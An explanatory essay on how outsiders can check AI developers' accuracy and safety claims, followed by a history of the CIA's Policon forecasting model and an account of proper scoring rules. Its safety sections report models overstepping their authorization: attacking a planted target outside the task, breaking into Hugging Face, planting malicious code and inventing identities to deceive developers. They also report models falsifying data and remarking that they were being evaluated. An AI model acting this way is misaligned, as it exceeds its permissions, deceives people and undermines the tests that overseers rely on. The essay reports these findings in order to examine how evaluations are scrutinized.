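# Verifying AI developers' claims about how accurate and how safe their models are

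## What developers claim and what it takes to check a claim

The developers of the leading AI models publish most of the figures that other people use to judge those models. A developer is a company that builds a model and controls access to it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or xAI. Their leading models are proprietary, meaning that the developer keeps the inner workings and training data private. Outsiders can send a proprietary model questions and read its answers, but they rarely see the full results of the tests that the developer ran before release.

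An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or how it behaves. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which lets people compare models. Developers report their results in a system card, which they publish with a new model (xAI calls it a "model card"). Some also publish risk reports, in which they argue that the danger from their models is at a stated level. Outside groups contribute to these documents, but developers do most of the testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, states that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house.

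Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that this leaves users, insurers, investors and policymakers in a weak position. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. That information rarely includes the exact test conditions or shows whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

### Four kinds of claim

The most familiar claim is a benchmark score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), released with the model in September, reports that Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, which tests how capably and safely a model handles clinicians' work.

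A failure rate is the share of cases in which a model does something wrong, and a refusal rate is the share in which it declines a request. xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5 reports a hallucination rate of 0.98 percent. xAI uses the term for how often the model makes an unsupported or invented claim when asked for information.

A forecasting record consists of predictions and their outcomes. The Astra card contains only a prediction, which is about the model's own behaviour. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, generate a new one. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent), so OpenAI estimates that Astra will misbehave seriously about half as often inside the company.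 Only monitoring of Astra's real work there can show whether that estimate is right. Developers can also test how well their models predict world events by entering them in ForecastBench, a public contest on questions that have no answer yet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* covers entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Superforecasters are people with exceptional forecasting records.

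A developer may also judge that risk is low. Anthropic now assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low rather than very low". Earlier in 2026 it had rated the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible". These ratings have no unit, so checking them requires checking the argument behind them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February at least makes that possible, because the company breaks its case into numbered claims, including one about what experience with earlier models would lead people to expect and another about what tests of the current models found.

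### The parts of a testable claim

Checking a figure requires knowing the model version, the set of test cases, the measure, the point of comparison, the number of trials and the margin of error. Each of these can change the result substantially.

Identifying a model version requires more than its name. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds. But Fable has extra safeguards that block some requests about biology and cybersecurity, so the two will score differently on the same questions. Anthropic also takes snapshots during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Scores also depend on settings, such as how long the model may reason before answering, and on the scaffold, the software and instructions around the model.

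The meaning of a failure rate depends on the cases tested. OpenAI built its main safety tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average use. Readers who treat such a rate as the chance of failure in an ordinary chat will greatly overestimate that chance. They will underestimate it if the test cases are easier than ordinary chats.

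Astra's score of 64.7 on HealthBench Professional includes a penalty for length. Long answers tend to score higher on this test, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Without the penalty, Astra scores 68.2. Both scores are correct, but a rival's unadjusted score is comparable only with the 68.2.

Comparisons between models also involve scoring choices that readers may not see. xAI compares Grok 4.5 with other companies' models on 29 in-house research tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol refused two of them, and xAI left those two out of Sol's score. Counting the refusals as failures would have lowered Sol's score by about 7 percent of its value. The exclusion favored a competitor, but readers would still want to know about it.

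The number of trials largely determines the margin of error. xAI lists a hallucination rate of 0.98 percent for Grok and 1.14 percent for GPT-5.5, but its written account of the test gives neither the number of questions nor a margin of error. If each model answered its own random sample, a gap that small would need roughly 31,000 questions per model to clear the usual 95 percent threshold. With a thousand questions each, it would be almost no evidence that the models differ. OpenAI gives the counts behind its Codex figures, so readers can work out the uncertainty themselves. If the flags are treated as independent, 34 against 73 is consistent with any true reduction between about 30 and 69 percent, and "roughly half" is a fair summary of that range.

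A claim also needs a date, because developers sometimes correct their results. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September after finding an error in the test's configuration. xAI corrected results on four evaluations in its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 five days after the card's first date.

### One sentence taken apart

OpenAI makes a safety claim near the top of *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its new model. It writes that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", and that "GPT‑6 Astra did this in 0% of cases". The test followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

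| Part of the claim | In the sentence | In OpenAI's system card |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The names of both models; no safeguards for Sol | No cyber safeguards in the test |
| Set of cases | Missing | The hardest problems from ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, with a tempting second target planted outside the task |
| Measure | Going beyond the authorized target | A "substantial attack" on the planted target |
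| Comparison | Sol, at 48 percent | Sol, at 55.4 percent with maximum reasoning effort |
| Number of trials | Missing | Missing from the written account of the test |
| Margin of error | Missing | Missing from the written account of the test |

The two figures for Sol probably come from different reasoning settings. The difference doesn't affect the main point, since Astra's figure is zero in both places, but someone trying to reproduce the 48% figure would need to know which setting to use.

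It matters more that the card omits the number of trials, because zero failures in 50 runs is much weaker evidence than zero in 5,000. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other AI agents in 0.2 percent of cases on this same test, which implies about 400 runs or more. Readers should not have to infer this number. OpenAI is candid about the result's limits, though. It writes that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real settings, and that Astra often considered in its written reasoning on these problems whether the task was impossible by design.

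### Four ways to check

An outsider can rerun a developer's test to see whether the score can be reproduced and, often, what it depends on. OpenAI announced that Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that the player must work out without instructions. ARC Prize, which owns the benchmark, ran the model itself and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a scaffold that keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next, as OpenAI's own software does. With ARC Prize's standard scaffold, which carries forward only the notes the model writes, its best score was 62.7 percent. At the low reasoning setting, the scores were 98.0 and 17.5 percent respectively. OpenAI's figure was correct for a particular way of running the model, and OpenAI mentioned the changed settings in a footnote.

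Rerunning a test repeats its faults. If the answers leaked into the training data, the second score will be as inflated as the first. Reruns can also be expensive. The two best ARC-AGI-3 runs cost about $19,000 and $26,000. Finally, a rerun requires access to the same model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on DeepLearning.AI, outsiders could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. The public version, Claude Fable 5, routed about 8 percent of one tester's tasks to an older model, so the tester's score combined the results of two models.

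Another option is to run a new test, which can show whether good behaviour extends beyond the situations the developer chose. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran such a test on Astra before launch, and OpenAI published the findings. The institute simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise, for example by slipping malicious code into a simulated open-source project or inventing identities to deceive the project's developers. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

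That 12 percent does not contradict OpenAI's zero, because the situations differ, but it makes the zero less reassuring. The new test's result is also uncertain, because Astra often considered in its written reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected the model's behavior. Apollo Research, another outside group, had just three days to test a near-final version of Astra. It saw the model falsify data in only 17 of 10,000 runs but considered such low rates weak evidence, partly because the model so often remarked that it was being evaluated.

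Outsiders cannot check some claims by running a test. To check a judgement that risk is low, for example, a reviewer has to inspect the developer's evidence and decide whether it supports the conclusion. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic shared non-public material, found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Inspection also suits experiments that few outsiders could afford to repeat. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked outside experts to review its attempts to retrain an openly available model for harmful purposes, and changed the procedure in response to their comments. A reviewer can find a gap in an argument or a badly designed experiment, but cannot easily detect results that the developer left out.

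The last check is to compare the claim with what later happened. This is the best check for forecasts of events, provided that the forecaster fixed the prediction in advance. It can also expose failures that tests of the public product would probably miss. Anthropic deployed its first models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's disclosure in August 2026 that the filters had not covered those chats for the first eleven months.

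A claim can be checked against events only after people have relied on it, and this check works poorly for rare disasters. Suppose one person puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. A year without a catastrophe has a 99 percent chance under the first estimate and a 90 percent chance under the second, so it favours the first estimate by a factor of only 1.1.

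Four organisations do much of the work of checking developers' claims. METR, a non-profit research group, runs its own tests of how long a task a model can complete and also inspects developers' evidence. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, mostly design new tests. Epoch AI, a research group, mostly runs benchmarks, including its own mathematics test FrontierMath, and publishes the scores side by side.

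### Why developers keep material private

Developers have real reasons not to publish everything, the most common being to protect trade secrets. Training methods and data are expensive to develop, and a rival could copy them from a detailed enough account.

Theft of the weights is a more serious worry, since anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI encrypts its stored copies of Astra because it rates the model as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A full description of the defences around those copies would help a thief.

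Publishing test content can be dangerous. While OpenAI was measuring Astra's hacking ability, the model found and used two previously unknown software flaws. Publishing a complete transcript would have given attackers a working way to exploit the flaws before the software's maintainers could fix them. Detailed questions and answers about making pathogens can also be dangerous to publish.

Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details are legitimately confidential and often should stay that way. They propose that independent experts see the material under strict terms and publish their conclusions, much as financial auditors do with company accounts. This arrangement seems right for weights, training methods and hazardous transcripts, but none of these reasons for confidentiality seems to apply to the number of times a developer ran a test.

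## The CIA's test of a political forecasting model

By the early 1980s, the CIA was using a computer model it called Policon to forecast political decisions in other countries. The model's inventor, the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, also sold forecasts through a consulting firm. His best-known credential was a CIA officer's finding that the model was right about 90 percent of the time. The finding was public, but outsiders could not see the records behind it, which is also true of many figures in today's system cards.

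### From expert opinions to a forecast

The model forecasts decisions that several parties bargain over, such as how fully France would join the US Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile-defence programme. An analyst places the possible outcomes on a scale, say from 0 for no participation to 100 for full participation. Country experts then supply three numbers for each player, meaning each person or group with a say in the decision. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes these as the player's current negotiating position (which may not be what it really wants), its potential influence over the others, and its salience, or the priority it gives to the issue. According to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*, Bueno de Mesquita does not ask the experts about the conflict's history or what they think will happen.

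The program then works through the players in pairs. Suppose that player A is deciding whether to press player B to adopt A's position. B resists with probability S, which is higher the more B cares about the issue. If B resists, A wins with probability P, which depends on the power of the two players and the support they expect from others. If B does not resist, A gets its way. Writing U for how much A values an outcome, a challenge is worth

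S × [P × U(win) + (1 − P) × U(lose)] + (1 − S) × U(win).

A can also leave B alone. The default chance that nothing then changes between them is 50 percent, unless the analyst has a better estimate. Otherwise B moves toward the weighted median, the point on the line with half of the players' combined weight on either side. This helps A if B starts on the far side of the median from A, and hurts A if B starts between A and the median.

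In an invented example, winning is worth 1 to A, losing is worth 0, S is 0.5 and P is 0.6. Challenging B is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1, or 0.8. If the present situation is worth 0.5 to A and B's drift would raise that to 0.7, leaving B alone is worth 0.6, so A does better to challenge. The program makes this calculation four times for each pair, because it also estimates how each player sees the other's choice.

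In Science News' account, the players make, accept and reject proposals in rounds until no player expects enough benefit from another proposal to justify the small burden of making it. The accepted proposals are the forecast. The process is easy to follow with two players, but a study of Iran's nuclear programme had 80, which makes 3,160 pairs. Bueno de Mesquita argues that human analysts can follow only five or six key players and that the computer's advantage is keeping track of the rest.

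The model may also have succeeded because the experts' numbers already contain most of the answer. Branislav Slantchev, a game theorist interviewed by Science News, thought that anyone with all this information should be able to predict the result fairly well. He still expected the model to beat the experts, because it strips out their ideology and prejudices. Finding out how much the bargaining calculation adds would require comparing it with a much simpler method that uses the same inputs.

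### What Stanley Feder found

Stanley Feder spent twenty years as a political analyst and intelligence officer at the CIA and the National Intelligence Council. His study of the model became public in 1995, when H. Bradford Westerfield included it in *Inside CIA's Private World*, a collection of declassified articles from the agency's internal journal. Feder wrote about the model again in 2002.

*Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) summarises the 1995 results using Feder's archery metaphor. The model and the experts who had supplied its data were both on target, meaning that they pointed in the right direction, about 90 percent of the time. But the model hit the bull's-eye, the exact outcome, about 60 percent of the time, twice as often as the experts.

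The model and the experts tied on the measure that produced the famous 90 percent figure. The evidence for the model is the large gap on the other measure, where it scored 60 percent and the experts roughly 30. The comparison is also a good one, because all the model's information about the players came from the experts.

Feder also reported that when the model and the experts disagreed, the model proved right. Either they very rarely disagreed about the general direction, or Feder mostly meant disagreements about the precise outcome. If the model had been right in every disagreement about the general direction, its on-target score would have exceeded the experts' by the share of cases in which they disagreed about it, but the two scores were about equal.

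Some of the model's lead in precision may come from the form of its forecasts. The model predicts a specific outcome, whereas Feder found that the CIA's analysts were vague even when they were right, and a vague forecast can hardly count as a bull's-eye. A policymaker may well prefer the specific forecast, but we can't infer from the gap how the analysts would have done if they had been required to name a point on the same scale.

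It is also unclear how close a forecast had to be to count as on target. Bueno de Mesquita concedes in his 2011 article that what the 90 percent means "is not as clear as I would like", since most of the assessments are not explicit about how they measured accuracy.

In the same article he attributes the figure to "independent auditors". Feder was independent in the sense that he had not invented the model, but he told Science News that he had used it well over a thousand times since the early 1980s. In a passage that Bueno de Mesquita quotes, Feder writes that "we foresaw the collapse of a number of governments" with this kind of analysis. He also argued that the CIA's culture had little room for such methods. He was therefore an experienced user and something of an advocate, and he was judging a record that was partly his own. Someone else should have scored the forecasts, particularly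 if scoring them took judgement. Feder's involvement does not make his numbers wrong, and a heavy user has good reason to care whether a tool works.

### How 90 percent became an advertisement

A 2007 magazine profile, of which the Hoover Institution published its own version, described the CIA's test as a face-off between the model and the agency's analysts. It quoted Feder as saying that the model had been accurate 90 percent of the time. Science News put the rate at more than 90 percent. Neither article reported that the analysts had also scored about 90 percent.

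Sources also differ on how many forecasts the figure covers. In the profile, Feder described testing the model on "scores of issues", while the profile's author credited Bueno de Mesquita with more than 2,000 accurate predictions. Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 article applies the 90 percent figure to more than 1,700 cases. These may be counts of different things, such as forecasts scored and forecasts made. A 90 percent hit rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way if the CIA scored 60 forecasts, and about 1.4 points if it scored 1,700, assuming the forecasts were independent of one another.

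The 90 percent figure was useful to the consulting firm Mesquita & Roundell, which charged at least $50,000 for a project covering two issues. At a 2009 Carnegie Council talk, *The Predictioneers Game*, the host cited the figure when introducing Bueno de Mesquita and named the CIA and the Department of Defense among his fans. Bueno de Mesquita was careful to credit the number to others, telling Science News, "This 90 percent is not my assessment."

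### Tetlock's objections

Philip Tetlock had spent two decades scoring thousands of predictions by hundreds of political experts, and found that many of the experts did no better than chance. In 2009 he reviewed Bueno de Mesquita's book *The Predictioneer's Game* in *Reading tarot on K Street*. He called the forecasting record impressive and praised Bueno de Mesquita for tracking his accuracy, which few social scientists do. But he did not think the 90 percent figure meant much. Bueno de Mesquita quoted and answered his objections in *Judging Judgment*.

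Tetlock pointed out that a weather forecaster can be right 90 percent of the time by predicting no rain in Phoenix. A hit rate is weak evidence of skill without some measure of how hard the questions were. Bueno de Mesquita replied with 18 sample questions from the government work, including who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran, whether the two Koreas would enter the United Nations and whether the coup in the Soviet Union would succeed. These questions were certainly important, and he is right that they do not look as easy as predicting rain in Phoenix.

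An important forecast can still be easy to get right. Before the 2004 US election, according to the Hoover profile, the Pentagon hired Bueno de Mesquita to assess the risk of an al-Qaeda attack in the United States. He predicted that there would be no attack and that Osama bin Laden's deputy would resurface around Thanksgiving. Both forecasts came true or nearly so (the deputy released a video just after the election). The forecast about the deputy was fairly specific. The forecast of no attack was very important, but it would have been correct in most periods of that length.

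Tetlock also noted that anyone can predict every war by always predicting war. A related complaint was that Bueno de Mesquita's model might do no better than assuming nothing would change. He answered both with a new test, using scores from Polity, a dataset that rates how democratic governments are, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Using only data from 1980, his model forecast the scores of about 100 countries for every year from 1981 to 2008. The rival forecast was that each country would keep its 1980 score.

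| Period | Model: average error | Nothing changes: average error | Model: median error | Nothing changes: median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–1990 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| 1991–2000 | 20 | 26 | 15 | 10 |
| 2001–2008 | 19 | 29 | 12 | 15 |

The errors are in points on the 100-point scale. In the 1980s, forecasting no change had half the model's average error. In the 1990s, it was still closer for the typical country, but the model did better on average because it made fewer very large errors. After 2000, the model had smaller errors both on average and for the typical country. On the simpler question of whether a country's system of government would change at all, the model was wrong for 8 of 98 countries, while always guessing "change" would have been wrong for 26. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about false alarms.

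Bueno de Mesquita attributes the model's poor start to its predicting changes too early, since they came only with the end of the Cold War. He may be right, but a forecast of change in 1983 is wrong if the change comes in 1990. A rule that every undemocratic country moves steadily toward democracy might have produced a similar pattern, and he did not test such a rule.

The larger problem is that he already knew how the period had turned out when he ran this test. Restricting the inputs to 1980 data keeps later facts about each country out of the calculation, but what he knew when he built the model could still have influenced its design. One of the four inputs came from a formula based on a theory he had published in 2009. The test also used a more complex successor to the model that the CIA had tested, so even a clear win would be little evidence for the old 90 percent figure.

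Tetlock's last objection was that beating individual experts is not impressive, because simply averaging their opinions often does it. Bueno de Mesquita replied that governments and businesses rely on experts, so improving on them has practical value, which is a fair answer to part of the objection. He also pointed to hundreds of forecasts that he and others had published in peer-reviewed outlets. Most were published before the outcomes were known, and some competed directly with other models.

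The best evidence on averaging comes from European Union decisions, for which researchers had expert estimates of each member's position, influence and salience. An early study of 21 European Community decisions put the old model's accuracy at 97 percent. But when Robert Thomson and colleagues tested it on a later set of EU decisions, in work published in 2006, it did much worse than in Feder's study. Christopher Achen, who took part in that project, found that an average of the members' positions, weighted by influence and salience, did as well as or better than any of the complex models, so the bargaining calculation did not improve accuracy in these cases. The CIA's test did not compare the model with a simple average like this.

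Bueno de Mesquita argues that EU members mostly cooperate and trade votes, whereas his models are meant for conflicts in which players can threaten one another. On the nine issues for which he had complete data, his newer model had an average error of 8.9 percent, against 11.8 percent for the weighted average. On all 162 issues, nearly all of which were missing one input, the errors were almost the same, at 22.8 and 22.5 percent. His explanation is plausible, but nine issues are too few to establish it.

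By 2011 the two men agreed that the remedy was prediction tournaments, in which rival methods answer the same questions. In *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Bueno de Mesquita called them "an essential ingredient" in finding out how accurate forecasts can be.

### The forecast of Khomeini's successor

The model's most famous success is a forecast that Bueno de Mesquita published in a 1984 paper. It predicted that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would emerge as Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini's death, as they did when Khomeini died five years later.

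The story became more dramatic over time. According to the Hoover profile, Rafsanjani was "an obscure junior cleric", Khomeini had already chosen someone else, and Iran experts denounced Bueno de Mesquita as a quack until events proved him right and his loudest critic apologised. In a 1996 article that helped establish the model's reputation, the political scientists James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett also wrote that Rafsanjani was widely seen as unimportant in 1984.

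In *Criticism of Bueno de Mesquita's Theories* (2011), the mathematician Moshe Sniedovich checked this story against the original paper, which contains a table of the influence that Iran experts had assigned to 27 groups and individuals. "Junior Clerics -- Rafsanjani" has 11.3 out of a total of 100, the third-highest figure in the table and above President Khamenei's 10.7. Ayatollah Montazeri, Khomeini's designated heir, has 0.1.

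Sniedovich also quotes a November 1982 *New York Times* report from Tehran. Most politicians there seemed to assume that three men would run the country after Khomeini: Rafsanjani, "regarded as the most able politician", Khamenei, and Montazeri, whom many considered weak. The 1984 forecast therefore named two of the three men whom Iranian politicians already expected to take over. The experts had given the third, Montazeri, almost no influence in the numbers they supplied to the model.

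Sniedovich slightly overstates his case in calling Rafsanjani the highest-ranking individual in the table, since the figure of 11.3 seems to belong to the junior clerics as a group. The forecast was still correct, specific and public five years in advance, which most political commentators can't claim of their own forecasts, but the table undermines the claim that it was astonishing. Sniedovich could show this because the 1984 paper included its inputs, whereas nobody outside the CIA can do the same for the forecasts in Feder's study.

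### Green's experiments with game theorists

Bueno de Mesquita describes his method as applied game theory, the mathematical study of how people act when the result depends on one another's choices. Critics of the model sometimes cite Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who tested whether game theorists can predict how real conflicts end.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, gave 21 game theorists disguised descriptions of six real conflicts and asked them to choose the most likely outcome of each from a list. They were right 37 percent of the time, against 28 percent for people using their unaided judgement. People who role-played the conflicts reached the real outcome 64 percent of the time. Some commentators suggested that the conflicts had not suited game theory, so Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting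 decisions in conflicts*, added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had chosen to study. Across these and five of the earlier conflicts, game theorists and students using their judgement were both right 31 percent of the time, barely above the 28 percent expected from random guessing. Role-players were right 62 percent of the time. More experienced game theorists did no better than the others.

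These results are a reason not to trust a forecast just because a game theorist made it, but they don't test Policon. Green defined game theory as whatever game theorists do when given a practical forecasting problem. Many of his participants spent less than 40 minutes on a short description, and nobody interviewed country experts about each player's influence or ran the bargaining calculation.

Green also noted, correctly, that the experts in the CIA's test had been accurate about as often as the model, a fact the advertising left out. Bueno de Mesquita complained, also correctly, that Green had left out the difference in bull's-eyes. Readers need both findings from Feder's result, but for years each side tended to quote the one that helped it.

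### What an outsider still could not check

The CIA's test had two features that many evaluations lack. According to Feder, the forecasts were made before the events, so nobody could adjust the model to fit a known answer. The agency also compared the model with people who had the same information, which provided a baseline for its score.

To confirm the 90 percent figure, an outsider would need the list of forecasts, the date and outcome of each one, and the rule for deciding what counted as on target. The CIA has released only a sample of the questions. According to Bueno de Mesquita, it has declassified the fact that analysts asked them, but not the years in which they asked them. One of the 18 is what the price of West Texas Intermediate crude oil will be. Without a date and a predicted price, an outsider can't judge whether that forecast was good or even difficult. Nor can an outsider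 tell whether Feder scored every forecast or only those with clear outcomes, or how well always predicting "nothing changes" would have done on the same questions.

Fenwick McKelvey filed a US Freedom of Information Act request, *Computer Simulations in World Politics*, asking the CIA for Policon's source code, training manuals and any studies of it from 1978 to 1990. The CIA sent initial responses in 2022, but in September 2025 the request's public page still listed it as awaiting a response.

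The CIA may have good reasons to protect its sources and some of its analysis, but the model's inputs may not have been very secret. Bueno de Mesquita told Science News that he once had his students assemble the data for a CIA forecast from news reports, and that more than 90 percent of them got the same result he had got at the agency's headquarters. If so, the CIA could have had a second team forecast the same events from public sources and published every forecast with its date. Later government programmes came closer to this by collecting dated forecasts from competing teams and scoring them all by the same rule.

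## Scoring rules for probability forecasts, and what a good score proves

If it rains on 10 percent of days in a town, a forecaster who says "no rain" every morning will be right 90 percent of the time without checking the weather. Policon became famous for the same hit rate. Nobody can interpret a hit rate without knowing the base rate, which is how often the event happens in the whole set of cases (here, 10 percent).

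In the spring of 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps predicted whether tornadoes would strike each of 18 districts. As Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*, 96.6 percent of the 2,803 forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published this result, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 percent of the time.

Yet Finley clearly knew something. Tornadoes occurred in only 1.8 percent of all cases, but in 28 of the 100 cases in which he predicted one. He scored lower than the know-nothing rule because his 72 false alarms outnumbered the 28 tornadoes he correctly predicted. The yes-or-no format was the main problem, because it gave him no way to say that a tornado was about fifteen times likelier than usual. He could have said so with a probability, but probability forecasts need a different kind of score.

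### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score that most forecasters now learn first. He worried about colleagues "playing the system" by choosing forecasts for their effect on the score rather than because they believed them.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says "no rain" has a gap of 1 on a tenth of days and no gap on the rest, for a score of 0.10. Someone who says "10 percent" every morning has a gap of 0.9 on the wet days and 0.1 on the dry ones, and so scores 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. That is slightly better, as it should be, since "10 percent" is at least true. (Brier's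 own version adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives figures twice as large. Anyone comparing published Brier scores has to check which version each author used.)

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Giving that outcome 100 percent scores 0, and giving it 50 percent scores 0.69. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

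The two rules part ways when a forecaster is confident and wrong.

| Probability given to an event that then failed to happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who goes from 99 to 100 percent adds almost nothing to the penalty for a miss. Under the logarithmic score, that penalty grows by 2.3 points with each tenfold cut in the probability left for being wrong. A single miss at 100 percent brings an infinite penalty, which no later forecasts can offset.

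The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters for anyone who states small risks. If the true chance of an accident is 1 percent and a company puts it at 0.01 percent, the understatement worsens the company's Brier score by about 1 percent on average, which is too little to notice. It worsens the logarithmic score by about 65 percent. The Brier score is a reasonable choice for events with mid-range probabilities, but it barely distinguishes a good estimate of a rare danger from one that is far too low.

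### Why an honest forecast scores best

Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say anything other than what they thought, and a little algebra shows that he found one. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p but states q. With probability p it rains and the score is (1 − q)². Otherwise the score is q². The forecaster therefore expects a score of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

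The forecaster controls only q. The last term is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so stating the honest belief gives the best expected score, and exaggerating or hedging makes it worse. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The logarithmic score is strictly proper too.

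Many sensible-looking scores don't reward honest forecasts. If the Weather Bureau had used the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap, a forecaster who believed there was a 30 percent chance of rain would expect a score of 0.42 for forecasting 30 percent and 0.30 for forecasting 0 percent, where lower is better. The best strategy would be to round every forecast to 0 or 100 percent, which would discard the information Finley needed to convey.

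No forecaster can remove the other term in the formula, p(1 − p), from the score. A forecaster who always gives a fair coin a 50 percent chance of heads has the odds exactly right and gets a Brier score of 0.25, while one who knows only that an event happens 1 percent of the time can forecast 1 percent every time and score about 0.01. Readers would therefore learn very little from a developer's announcement that its new model had a Brier score of 0.01 unless the developer also reported how predictable the events were.

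Strictly proper rules can also rank the same forecasters differently. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two forecasters who assign chances of 90 percent and 51 percent to an event whose true chance is 70 percent. The Brier score favours the 51 percent forecast, while the spherical score, another strictly proper rule, favours the 90 percent forecast. Both rules are valid but measure distance from the truth differently, so a developer that chooses its rule after seeing the results can sometimes choose which forecaster wins.

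### What goes into a score

Very different kinds of forecaster can get the same score. In 85 rain forecasts that Brier tabulated, it rained only half the time when the forecaster had given a probability of 80 percent or more. These forecasts were poorly calibrated, meaning that it did not rain as often as the stated probabilities implied. But they were still useful, because it rained just 7 percent of the time when the forecaster had given less than 20 percent.

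In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of Finley's forecasts, found a way to separate the two qualities. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets out the formulas. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. For each group, let w be its share of all forecasts, P the stated probability and f the frequency with which the event actually happened. Let b be the base rate across all groups. Then

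Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty,

where the calibration error is the sum of w(f − P)² over the groups, resolution is the sum of w(f − b)², and uncertainty is b(1 − b). Meteorologists usually call the calibration error "reliability", which is confusing because a high value is bad.

Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates more likely cases from less likely ones. It is the only component that requires knowledge of individual cases. Uncertainty depends entirely on the events, so a forecaster cannot change it.

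Suppose a third forecaster arrives in the rainy town. Over 100 days, she forecasts a 50 percent chance of rain on 20 days, and it rains on 8 of them. She forecasts a 5 percent chance on the other 80 days, and it rains on 2 of them.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no rain" | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | −11% |
| Always "10 percent" | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0% |
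| "50 percent" or "5 percent" | 0.0025 | 0.0225 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 22% |

The newcomer is worse calibrated than the person who says "10 percent" every day, but she is a much better forecaster. Siegert gives a simple interpretation of the score's components. Correcting her forecasts to the frequencies that followed, 40 percent and 2.5 percent, would improve her score from 0.07 to 0.0675. That improvement is her calibration error. The difference between the corrected score and the base-rate score of 0.09 is her resolution.

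The last column gives skill, the percentage by which a forecast's error is smaller than that of a simple baseline:

skill = 100 × (1 − forecast's score ÷ baseline's score).

The baseline here is the base rate. A forecaster who always says "no rain" has negative skill, despite being right 90 percent of the time. The formula also works for other measures of error, and weather services use it to grade hurricane forecasts.

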